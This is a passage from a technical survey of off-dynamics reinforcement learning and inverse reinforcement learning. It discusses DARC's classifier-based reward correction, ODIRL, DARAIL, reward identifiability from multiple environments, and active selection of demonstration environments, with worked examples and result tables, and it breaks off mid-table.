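To check this on the same transition, suppose the logs contain its state-action pair 100 times from the source and 10 times from the target. The transition to $s'$ then appears 80 times in the source data and twice in the target data. The first log-odds are $\ln(2/80)=-3.69$ and the second are $\ln(10/100)=-2.30$. Their difference is $-1.39$, as before. Using the first classifier alone would add a penalty of 2.30 only because the source logs are larger. When Eysenbach and colleagues left out the second classifier, performance fell considerably.

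One round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. The agent collects transitions in the source and, for every ten of them, one in the target.
2. Both classifiers take a gradient step on data from the two collections.
3. The program adds $\Delta r$ to the rewards of the source transitions.
4. The policy improves on these corrected rewards, using soft actor-critic.

Eysenbach and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the classifiers' inputs. The agent did poorly with little or no noise, probably because the classifiers overfitted the few target transitions. Too much noise also hurt performance.

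The classifiers need the actions as well as the states. In one cell of a gridworld, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two environments. Because the data came from a random policy, the state-to-state transitions looked identical in both. An older method whose classifier ignored the action never solved the task, while DARC solved it in 80 per cent of trials. Recordings without actions, such as videos, are therefore not enough to estimate this ratio.

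### What DARC achieved, and what its theorem covers

The main tests used four simulated tasks. In three of them, an arm, a HalfCheetah and an Ant each had one joint disabled in the target. In the fourth, a HalfCheetah had an obstacle behind it only in the target. DARC matched or beat reinforcement learning in the target on three of the four tasks while using 5 to 10 times fewer target transitions. Each result averages three runs. Fine-tuning a source policy in the target did about as well as DARC on the arm and on the HalfCheetah with the disabled joint. Weighting the source transitions by the ratio itself, instead of adding its logarithm to the reward, did worse than DARC.

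In another test, the task reward was zero everywhere. Practice episodes for a simulated humanoid always lasted 300 steps, but episodes in the target environment ended when the robot fell. DARC taught the robot to stand for nearly the whole episode. This is useful for safety, but the correction can produce purposeful behaviour alone, which makes it harder to infer an expert's goal from a corrected reward.

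Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, under an assumption, DARC's policy loses at most $4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of entropy-regularized return in the target. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest return of any trajectory, and $\epsilon$ limits the total KL divergence between the two dynamics along an episode. Using the example's action once, with two possible outcomes, adds 0.83 to this divergence. The bound is then about $2.6R_{\max}$, but two returns can't differ by more than $2R_{\max}$, so the theorem is informative only if the policy hardly ever uses actions whose outcomes differ between the two dynamics.

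The stated assumption is that the best target policy earns nearly the same return in both environments, but the proof requires the stronger condition that this policy's transitions are similar in both. The same action could lead to different but equally good states in the two environments, which would satisfy the stated assumption and still make the divergence infinite. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang et al., 2024) uses the stronger condition in its analysis of DARC.

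The parking example violates either version. Suppose that in the practice car, pushing the lever up reaches the bay 95 per cent of the time and pushing it down 5 per cent, and that the target car's gearbox reverses these probabilities. Both actions have the same average correction, $-2.65$, so the agent keeps pushing the lever up and parks only 5 per cent of the time in the target car. The correction can steer the agent away from actions that work differently in the target, but the agent can't learn from it what those actions do there.

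### Learning the reward from another environment's demonstrations

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*, put the ratio into AIRL, the adversarial method whose discriminator contains a reward $f$ and the learner's action probability. Their method, ODIRL, takes demonstrations from the real world and learns a reward in a simulator. They call the expert's environment the source and the learner's the target, so in the notation used here their dynamics difference is

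$$\mathcal{DD}(s,a,s')=\log T_L(s'|s,a)-\log T_E(s'|s,a).$$

AIRL needs demonstrations from an expert in the learner's environment, and none exists. Kang and colleagues imagine one. The real expert's trajectories have probabilities proportional to $\prod_t T_E\exp(r)$, and the imagined expert's to $\prod_t T_L\exp(f)$. The two distributions are equal if $f+\mathcal{DD}=r$ for every transition, up to a constant. So when the discriminator sees a demonstration, ODIRL puts $f+\mathcal{DD}$ where AIRL has $f$:

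$$D'(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp\big(f(s,a)+\mathcal{DD}(s,a,s')\big)}{\exp\big(f(s,a)+\mathcal{DD}(s,a,s')\big)+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The discriminator keeps AIRL's form on the learner's own data, and the learner trains on $f$. The two classifiers estimate $\mathcal{DD}$ as in DARC, and a weight $\alpha$ scales the influence of $\mathcal{DD}$. The learner must occasionally act in the expert's environment, once for every 30 or 100 simulator steps in the experiments. Recordings of the expert are therefore not enough to run the method as published.

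Kang and colleagues say that their derivation guarantees a reward suited to the simulator, but they prove no bound on the learner's return. Their argument requires exact classifiers, overlapping environments, and an $f$ that can equal $r-\mathcal{DD}$ everywhere. The last condition generally fails if $f$ depends only on the state and action, because $\mathcal{DD}$ also depends on the next state. The derivation minimizes a KL divergence over $f$, but the average of $\mathcal{DD}$ over a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't depend on $f$, so it can't affect the minimizer. (The printed formula takes this average over the imagined expert's trajectories, but it should be over the real demonstrations.) In a one-step task where $f$ depends only on the state and action, the exact minimum is $f=r$, with no correction. The trajectory model assumes that an agent can influence random transitions, so it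 describes real agents well only in deterministic environments, where the logarithm of the ratio for a demonstrated transition is either zero or infinite.

### Which way the correction points

For a transition with probability 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for the learner, $\mathcal{DD}$ is $-1.39$. Solving $f+\mathcal{DD}=r$ gives $f=r+1.39$, so the learner gets a higher reward for a transition it is less likely to make than the expert. Kang and colleagues describe the opposite effect, writing that their method gives higher rewards to demonstrations that don't exploit differences between the two environments. That would mean $f=r-1.39$ here.

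$-\mathcal{DD}$ is exactly DARC's correction for an agent that trains in the learner's simulator in order to act in the expert's environment. This reward would therefore suit someone who trains a policy in simulation and then deploys it in the real world, a step that Kang and colleagues mention but don't test. A learner that stays in its own environment should optimize $r$ itself.

ODIRL also applies the correction only to the expert's data, where $-\mathcal{DD}$ has mean $\mathrm{KL}(T_E\|T_L)$. This is nonnegative, so the correction is a bonus on average. The expert rarely makes the transitions that only the simulator allows, so any penalty for them depends on how the network generalizes.

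In the three-state example, the expert's $a_1$ fails 10 per cent of the time and the learner's never does, so each recorded failure has $\mathcal{DD}=-\infty$ and pushes $f$ up without limit. If $f$ scores actions, the bonus goes to $a_1$, which happens to be right. If $f$ scores the state reached, the bonus goes to the bad state $s_2$, and the learner can collect it by choosing $a_2$. A problem this small is a good place to test the sign and inputs of $f$ before moving to a robot.

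### The experiments on hetero-domain IRL

Kang and colleagues used three tasks.

- In PointMaze, a point had to get around a wall that was longer in the learner's environment than in the expert's.
- The learner's HalfCheetah had disabled shoulder and hip joints.
- The learner's Ant had four disabled joints in its hind legs.

The baselines were I2L, a state-alignment method called SAIL, and both GAIL and AIRL trained in the simulator on the expert's data. Kang and colleagues also trained AIRL in the expert's environment and transferred its state-only reward, including runs with 30 or 100 times as many gradient steps. They measured returns with the true reward, which was the negative distance to the goal, and reported them as learning curves over three random seeds, without a table of final values.

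ODIRL did much better than the baselines on PointMaze and Ant and about as well as the best of them on HalfCheetah. In the maze, AIRL's learner lingered at the corner closest to the goal, while ODIRL's went around the longer wall. Running the expert's policy in the learner's environment failed on all three tasks. GAIL beat AIRL in the simulator, which surprised Kang and colleagues. They suggest that the mismatch in dynamics distorted AIRL's state-only reward.

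The comparison with transferred AIRL depends on how many steps each method gets in the expert's environment. Kang and colleagues gave AIRL only as many as ODIRL, and with too few steps AIRL learns a poor reward even before transfer. The result favours ODIRL when access to the expert's environment is limited, but it doesn't show how ODIRL compares with an AIRL reward learned there with ample training.

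They also varied $\alpha$ in the maze. At $\alpha=0$ the method reduces to AIRL. The learner failed with small values and went around the wall with larger ones. The term clearly helped, but the maze results don't show whether it helped for the reason given in the text or the one implied by the formula.

### Environments that hardly overlap

DARC requires every transition that is possible in the target to be possible in the source. Otherwise, the best target behaviour may involve something the agent can never practise. The source may allow transitions that are impossible in the target, such as walking through a wall that exists only there, because the reward correction should penalise them heavily. Eysenbach and colleagues name insufficient randomness in the source as their method's main limitation, and suggest adding noise to the source dynamics or combining several sources.

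The size of the correction depends strongly on the noise, even when the physical difference between the robots stays the same. Suppose the same command moves two robots' hands to points that are 1 millimetre apart on average, and each landing point has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ millimetres. The average correction per step is then $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is $-0.5$ with noise of 1 millimetre, $-50$ with 0.1 millimetres, and $-\infty$ without noise.

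In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a gridworld in which DARC's agent never left the first room. The source and target layouts differed at four positions on the way out, and DARC's penalty at those positions made leaving look worse than staying, although the differing next states were about equally good for reaching the goal. Their method, VGDF, learns a model of the target and keeps the quarter of source transitions whose next states are closest in value to the ones the model predicts. In IRL, these values depend on the learned reward, so VGDF would have to repeat the selection as that reward changes.

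In *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the ratio with a Wasserstein distance, which stays finite even where source and target transitions don't overlap. They fit a generative model to logged source transitions, then fit another that moves its predictions to the target's next states. The average distance moved estimates the mismatch. The agent uses logged transitions where the estimate is small and explores the target where it is large. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the KL divergence but estimates it separately for clusters of data, then filters out source transitions that don't match the target. Both methods assume a known reward, and neither turns the mismatch into a term that could contaminate a learned reward.

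### Classifier errors

Any error in the classifiers goes directly into the reward. If a classifier outputs 0.001 where the correct probability is 0.01, the correction is wrong by 2.3, which is more than the whole correction in the worked example. Such errors are most likely for rare transitions. If the two environments don't overlap at all, a classifier can separate their data perfectly. Its log-odds then keep growing as long as it trains, so the size of the penalty depends on when training stops.

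Clipping the ratio limits the damage from noise. Guo and colleagues clipped it to between 0.01 and 100 in every method they compared that uses it as a weight, a range that corresponds to a correction between $-4.6$ and 4.6. On some tasks, weighting the transitions by the ratio worked well with this interval, but returns fell significantly with a wider one, which let in too much noise, or a narrower one, which removed the information about the dynamics.

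*Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026) trains the two classifiers for a bus-control problem but uses the ratio only to diagnose the mismatch, never to change the training. It also holds out whole trajectories for validation, because neighbouring records from one trajectory are so alike that a random split would make the classifiers look better than they are. An engineer can run the same checks before deciding whether to put the ratio in the reward.

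### Combining the correction with imitation

Guo and colleagues tested how well DARC's policy transfers from the source environment to the target. In one test, they disabled a joint in the source but not in the target, the reverse of most of DARC's original tests, so some transitions possible in the target were impossible in the source. In another, they raised the target's gravity by 50%. DARC's policy performed much worse in the target than in the source.

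Their method, DARAIL, treats DARC's practice trajectories as demonstrations. These resemble the best target behaviour but come from the wrong dynamics, which is the problem that state-only imitation addresses. A GAIfO discriminator $D$, high on learner data, compares state transitions, and the learner again practises mostly in the source, with about 1 per cent of its transitions from the target. Its reward is

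$$R=-\log D+w\,(r+\log D),\qquad w=\frac{T_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a)}{T_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a)}.$$

The learner receives the true reward where the environments agree ($w=1$), and only the discriminator's reward where a practice transition is impossible in the target ($w=0$). The table shows average returns (higher is better). "Imitation only" is DARAIL without the true reward in this second stage.

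| | DARC in source | DARC in target | Imitation only | DARAIL | Optimal in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, broken source | 6,995 | 4,133 | 6,402 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Ant, broken source | 5,197 | 4,280 | 3,239 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker2d, broken source | 3,896 | 2,669 | 2,330 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Reacher, broken source | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 2,666 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
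| Ant, gravity | 2,170 | 1,587 | 990 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 525 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Reacher, gravity | −17.2 | −55.3 | −16.5 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARAIL achieved a higher target return than DARC in every row. Without the true reward in the second stage, it did so in only five of the eight rows, and its return on Walker2d under changed gravity fell from 4,409 to 525. An IRL user doesn't have the true reward, so the "imitation only" column is the better guide, though even those results used demonstrations that DARC produced with the true reward. DARAIL's error bound also grows with the largest value of $w$, so DARAIL too needs environments that overlap.

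*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) applies density ratios to imitation itself. Its method, AdaptDICE, combines ratio estimates from the source and target environments and did better than its baselines on Hopper and Ant robots with altered dynamics. Relying more on the target's ratio generally worked better when the gap between environments was large.

### A common benchmark

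Most of these methods come with their own test environments, which makes their results hard to compare. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a shared benchmark with 80 locomotion tasks, 18 Ant mazes and 24 tasks for a simulated hand. In the main comparison, each method got a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, and every task had a known reward.

No method did best everywhere. Off-dynamics methods often failed on the hand tasks, where only DARC and weighting by the ratio did comparatively well. When the Ant's friction was halved in the target, both methods learned fairly good source policies but typically struggled in the target. No method achieved meaningful returns in the mazes, where the target had different walls. The walls also differ in Kang and colleagues' PointMaze, but it is much simpler, so ODIRL's success there may not extend to a walking robot.

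Pooling the data from both environments and ignoring the mismatch often worked well, sometimes better than methods designed to handle it. Comparison with the pooled method is therefore a simple way to check whether the ratio improves the results. Lyu and colleagues also found no definite relation between a policy's return in the source and in the target, so a high return in the source is weak evidence that the correction has worked.

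### A reward for one pair of environments

The reward in ODIRL's formula contains $\log(T_E/T_L)$, so it is specific to one pair of expert and learner environments. In the worked example, $f$ includes a bonus of 1.39 because the learner makes the transition a quarter as often as the expert. On a third machine that makes it as often as the expert does, the bonus should be zero. Kang and colleagues evaluated their reward only in the simulator where they learned it.

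To get a reusable reward, one could learn a state-only $r_\theta$, train the learner on $r_\theta-\mathcal{DD}$, and drop $\mathcal{DD}$ before planning for any other machine. During reward learning, the learner would behave roughly as if it were in the expert's environment, as MCE IRL with $T_E$ achieves when a model of that environment exists. Kang and colleagues did not try this. It would still need overlapping environments and accurate classifiers, and it would fail, as DARC does, when the same action has opposite effects in the two environments.

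## Combining demonstrations from several environments into one reward

ODIRL's reward suits only one pair of environments, and AIRL's state-only reward cannot depend on the action. With demonstrations from several environments, the engineer can instead look for a single reward that explains all of them. The task stays the same across environments, but the parts of a learned reward that come from the dynamics usually stop fitting when the dynamics change.

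### What one environment leaves open

Suppose two environments share the states A and B and the actions "stay" and "move". Staying always keeps the agent in its current state. Moving always takes it to the other state in the first environment, but in the second it does so half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, whatever the action, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

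Potential shaping adds the expected value of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward without changing which policies are optimal. The table shows this term when $\Phi$ is 0 in state A and 1 in state B.

| | First environment | Second environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at A | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| Stay at B | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Move at B | −1 | −0.55 | −0.45 |

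An expert in the first environment behaves the same whether or not the reward contains the first column, so its demonstrations can't show which is the case. In the second environment, where only the second column is harmless, a learned reward that contains the first column wrongly adds 0.45 to moving at A and subtracts 0.45 from moving at B.

The error can be much worse in a third environment. Suppose the two controls are swapped, like the gear lever in the parking example, so that "stay" changes the state and "move" doesn't. The true reward plus the first column gives 0.9 for "move" at A and 0 for "move" at B. An agent that maximizes this reward goes to A and keeps pressing "move", for which it gets no true reward.

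Demonstrations from both environments remove the ambiguity. If two rewards explain both experts, their difference must be a shaping term in each environment, for some function $\Phi_1$ in the first and $\Phi_2$ in the second. Staying has the same result in both, so the rows for staying give $-0.1\,\Phi_1(s) = -0.1\,\Phi_2(s)$, and the two functions are equal. Call them $\Phi$. The row for moving at A then gives

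$$0.9\,\Phi(B)-\Phi(A) \;=\; 0.45\,\Phi(A)+0.45\,\Phi(B)-\Phi(A),$$

which holds only if $\Phi(A)=\Phi(B)$. A constant $\Phi$ changes every reward by the same amount and never affects behaviour, so this constant is all that remains undetermined.

### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general version. They assume a soft-optimal expert whose policy $\pi$ is known exactly. For any function $v$ of the states, exactly one reward produces this policy with $v$ as its value function:

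$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the temperature, the weight of the entropy bonus. One environment therefore leaves one free number for each state. Two environments with a shared reward give two such expressions, which must agree for every state and action. If the two value functions can only be shifted by constants without breaking this agreement, the reward is determined up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one potential in each environment can produce the same shaped reward.

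*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank test for this condition. The test places the matrices $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ and $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$ side by side for each action $a$, then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. In the A/B example, the rank is 3, so the condition holds. It also held for 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and for a 100-cell grid in which the agent's move was replaced by a random step 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other.

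Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient (has a higher discount factor). This works in the A/B example, but the engineer has to know both discount factors, which is hard when the experts are people.

The rank test is pass or fail, and a pair of environments that barely passes is of little practical use. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses an angle instead. For each environment, the reward changes that can't be detected from the expert's behaviour form a subspace. Two such subspaces always share the direction of constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The second principal angle measures how close they come to sharing another direction. The larger this angle is, the better the recovered reward transfers.

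The next table varies how often moving succeeds in the second environment. The last column gives the number of recorded choices needed in that environment for the two predictions to differ by two standard errors, if the first expert's behaviour is already known.

| Success rate of moving | Chance of moving at A, true reward | Same, shaped reward | Second principal angle | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
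| 0.9 | 70.9% | 71.1% | 0.3° | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 69.4% | 71.1% | 2.7° | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 71.1% | 16.6° | 105 |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but only the last is practical. An engineer who can choose the second environment should make it as different from the first as the task allows.

A tiny error in the estimated dynamics can raise a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. They call this value an eigenvalue, but only square matrices have eigenvalues, and this one isn't square. In the A/B example the singular value is 0.042, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.023, which allows an error of about 1.2 percentage points in the success rate of moving.

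### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward whenever the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A bonus for every windy day changes no decision in any environment, so demonstrations can't reveal it and getting it wrong does no harm.

The learner needs only a weaker condition, that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives the right behaviour under $T_L$. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds exactly when observing another expert acting under $T_L$ would not narrow down the reward any further, and they also give a rank test for it. In a grid with wind, experts in four environments with different wind distributions were enough for transfer to any other wind distribution, although the reward was never fully determined.

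A second test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, but two experts gave only 552. The transfer condition still held for a third environment with fluctuations at least 15 times as large as in the first two. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), two experts were enough to determine it exactly, including the constant.

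### One reward for all the demonstrators

To estimate the reward from real recordings, one can add up the log-likelihoods of the demonstrations, modelling each demonstrator in its own environment. For a data set $\mathcal{D}_i$ recorded under dynamics $T_i$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_i\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\log\pi_{\theta,T_i}(a|s),$$

where $\pi_{\theta,T_i}$ is the soft-optimal policy for the shared reward $r_\theta$ under $T_i$. Training follows MCE IRL, except that in each round the program compares the soft-optimal policy's occupancy with the expert's separately in every environment, then adds up the differences to update the shared reward.

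The learner's dynamics $T_L$ are used only at the end, when the learner plans with the learned reward. Training therefore avoids the mismatch that causes problems for standard MCE IRL, but it requires a model or simulator of every demonstrator's environment.

This procedure avoids the pooling problem of randomizing only the learner's simulator, where too many visits in one simulator can offset too few in another. With enough data, the true reward maximizes each term of the sum, so any other reward that maximizes the sum must also maximize each term and therefore explain every expert's behavior.

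Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two versions of the joint likelihood. The Bayesian version samples rewards in proportion to their prior probability times the likelihood, and can infer the expert's temperature along with the reward. It is practical only for small problems. The other version, AIRL-ME, extends AIRL to several environments. Each environment gets its own policy and its own discriminator, built on

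$$f_i(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

All the discriminators share the reward $g$, while each has its own shaping term $h_i$, so differences between the environments' value functions don't distort $g$.

### Penalizing features that differ between demonstrators

A shared reward can also encode the demonstrators' habits. Suppose three groups of people cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right, and the largest group likes to walk along one edge. A flexible reward model trained on all the trajectories may reward walking along that edge, because most of the data labelled "expert" comes from there. If an obstacle later blocks the edge, this reward becomes useless.

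Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep the groups separate and add a penalty. They write the reward as $\psi^\top\phi(s)$, where a neural network learns the features $\phi$ and $\psi$ holds their weights. For group $e$, the penalty is

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\phi]\,\big\|^2,$$

the squared difference between the features' average totals in that group's data and those predicted by the model $p$. A feature such as "on the left edge" has very different averages in the three groups, so no single model can match all of them, and the network learns to do without it. "At the goal" has the same average in every group and survives. (The printed objectives add the penalty to a quantity that the algorithm maximizes, which would encourage disagreement between groups. It should be subtracted.)

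In the grid, the penalized reward captured all three routes, whereas unpenalized maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the groups' paths. The adversarial version applies the penalty to the discriminator. Ovinnikov and colleagues trained it on 10 demonstrations per robot, then changed the robots' mass, joint ranges, motor ranges or friction, and trained new policies on the learned reward. When mass was changed, the penalty improved AIRL's rewards on three of five robots over a wide range of perturbations and didn't hurt the other two. However, they chose the penalty's weight for each robot based on the results, and the returns varied widely. For example, the unpenalized AIRL reward on the Ant gave an average return of 581 with a spread of 1,049.

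They say the method also applies to demonstrators in different environments, but in their experiments the demonstrators differed only in preferences and in noise added to their actions. Different dynamics complicate the penalty. In the A/B example, an expert with the true reward spends 71 per cent of its time in B in the first environment and 69 per cent in the second, and this gap grows as moving gets harder. If the model's prediction came from a single environment, the penalty would push the network to discard "being in B", which is the whole task. Each group's prediction should therefore come from its own dynamics.

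### Imitating one expert per environment

RIME, the method from *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, also uses an expert in each of several environments, but it returns one policy and no reward. The learner practises in all $N$ environments with this single policy. For every pair of a practice environment $i$ and an expert $j$, a discriminator $D_{ij}$ learns to separate the learner's data from that expert's data. Its output is high for the expert. In environment $i$, the learner receives

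$$\min_j\,\big[-\log\big(1-D_{ij}(s,a)\big)\big],$$

so it always has to improve its resemblance to the expert it currently resembles least. Four environments require 16 discriminators, though networks that share most of their weights bring the cost down to roughly that of four and do about as well.

One can recover a policy from its occupancy averaged over several environments by dividing the averaged state-action occupancy by the averaged state occupancy, since the policy is the same in all of them. The paper argues for matching action choices instead of occupancies because it wrongly claims that this can't be done. The obstacle to matching occupancies is that each expert follows a different policy, so the average of their occupancies may not correspond to good behaviour in any of the environments.

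In the experiments, each expert supplied 50 trajectories, and the learner acted under gravity from 50 to 150 per cent of normal, in steps of 5 percentage points. The table gives the average and the worst return on the one-legged Hopper. The baseline is GAIL with a single discriminator for the data from all environments.

| Gravity of the experts' environments | RIME, average | RIME, worst | Pooled GAIL, average | Pooled GAIL, worst |
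|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 150% | 2,887 | 2,332 | 1,798 | 959 |
| 50%, 100% and 150% | 3,164 | 2,316 | 2,905 | 2,290 |

RIME's advantage was large with two experts but small with three. When both gravity and mass varied and the experts covered only the four corners of the range, RIME averaged 3,043, compared with 1,636 for pooled GAIL. So RIME is most useful for interpolating between a few widely spaced environments.

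RIME's policy has no input that describes the environment, so it can't handle both gearboxes in the parking example. A shared reward would solve this case, because the learner works out its own actions under $T_L$.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations usually cost more than changes to the environment, so the choice of environments matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose each new environment to expose the weaknesses of what the learner currently believes about the reward:

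$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

The expectation is over the rewards that are still plausible, $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best return for reward $R$ in environment $T$, and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is the return of a single policy used for all of those rewards. Suppose the goal, worth 1, is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In an open maze, any single policy loses 0.5 on average. In a maze where only the right side is reachable, going right loses nothing under either reward. The method therefore chooses the open maze, where the loss is larger.

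One experiment tested this in a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava, using two expert trajectories in each of three layouts. The adaptive method found all three goals and all the lava strips. Demonstrations in one fixed layout revealed only the nearest goal, because the expert always went there. Randomly placed obstacles didn't reveal all the goals either, and sometimes produced mazes that the expert couldn't solve.

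For continuous control, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined the idea with AIRL-ME. They compared this with choosing demonstration environments at random (domain randomization) and with AIRL in one fixed environment. Every method received 50 expert trajectories. The table gives performance in 10 environments where no expert had acted, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100.

| | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Average |
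|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | 56.8 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | 50.5 |
| One environment (AIRL) | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | 36.5 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 | −3.5 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 38.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 | 33.0 |

Using several environments instead of one raised the average score by 14 points, and choosing them carefully added another 6, although random choice did slightly better than careful choice on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, plain copying beat every reward-learning method because the same movements worked under all the altered physics. RIME did badly outside Hopper, possibly because these environments differed more from one another than those in its own experiments.

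In the continuous maze, the adaptive method's score rose to about 65 with 25 trajectories and then levelled off, while AIRL hardly improved with more trajectories from the same environment. The adaptive method needs a lot of computation, though, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found AIRL's reward estimates unstable.

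### Selecting environments by information gain

Villin and colleagues developed a cheaper rule that also comes with a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. For data from dynamics $P_i$, the loss is essentially

$$\ell_i(\theta)=V^*_{P_i}(\theta)-\theta^\top\hat\phi_i,$$

the best entropy-regularized return under weights $\theta$ minus the return of the expert's recorded features $\hat\phi_i$ under the same weights. Its gradient is the learner's expected features minus the expert's, as in MCE IRL, and the losses from all rounds are added together. The method first removes the directions of $\theta$ that $P_i$ can't inform, such as shaping terms, so that sampling noise doesn't push the estimate along them.

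The curvature of $V^*_P$ measures how much the soft-optimal policy under $P$ changes with $\theta$, and therefore how much a demonstration under $P$ would reveal about $\theta$. The information gain of $P$ is the largest ratio, over all directions in $\theta$, of this curvature to the total already collected. For example, suppose one environment adds 5 units of information in a direction where the learner has 10, and another adds 0.2 in a direction where the learner has 0.1. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the rule selects the second environment.

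The algorithm has two phases.

1. During the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn. Before this, the estimate of $\theta$ is too poor to predict which environments are informative.
2. Afterwards, the learner repeatedly estimates $\theta$, computes the information gain of every environment, and requests a demonstration from the one with the largest gain.

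Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas their bound for taking turns among the environments throughout grows with that number. An environment outside the available set has an additional loss that no amount of data removes, because the task there may depend on parts of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments.

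In the first experiments, the learner could choose among 10 randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and received 100 trajectories. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. Rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments in the first set, but well between some pairs and badly between others in the second.

| | Uniformly different | Unevenly different |
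|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Active selection helped little when the environments were about equally informative, but reduced the loss by about a third when they weren't. In both sets, IRL from one environment did worse than copying the expert, so a reward fitted to a single environment may transfer poorly even when the expert fits the model perfectly.

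The largest saving came in a set of 100 random mazes, where active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. That result is for the version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 trajectories. The warm-up length that the theory requires depends on the unknown reward and can't be computed, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget. Taking turns also visits each maze only once in 100 trajectories, which favours any method that can skip uninformative mazes.

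The rule often selected mazes in which no goal was reachable. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard unsolvable mazes as uninformative, which is probably closer to the truth for human demonstrators. A person who can't reach the goal may stop or go back to the start, and either would count as evidence about the reward under the model. An engineer working with people should restrict the choice to environments where the task can be done.

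### When the demonstrators differ in other ways

These methods assume that all the demonstrators want the same thing, that their temperatures are known and that the models of their environments are correct. They also need shared states and actions, which demonstrators with different bodies may lack. The A/B example shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. In each row of the next table, the reward reproduces both experts' behaviour exactly under the engineer's assumptions. The last column gives the prediction from that reward for a third environment, where moving succeeds one time in ten.

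| What is wrong | Stay at A | Move at A | Stay at B | Move at B | Chance of moving at A in the third environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 61.6% |
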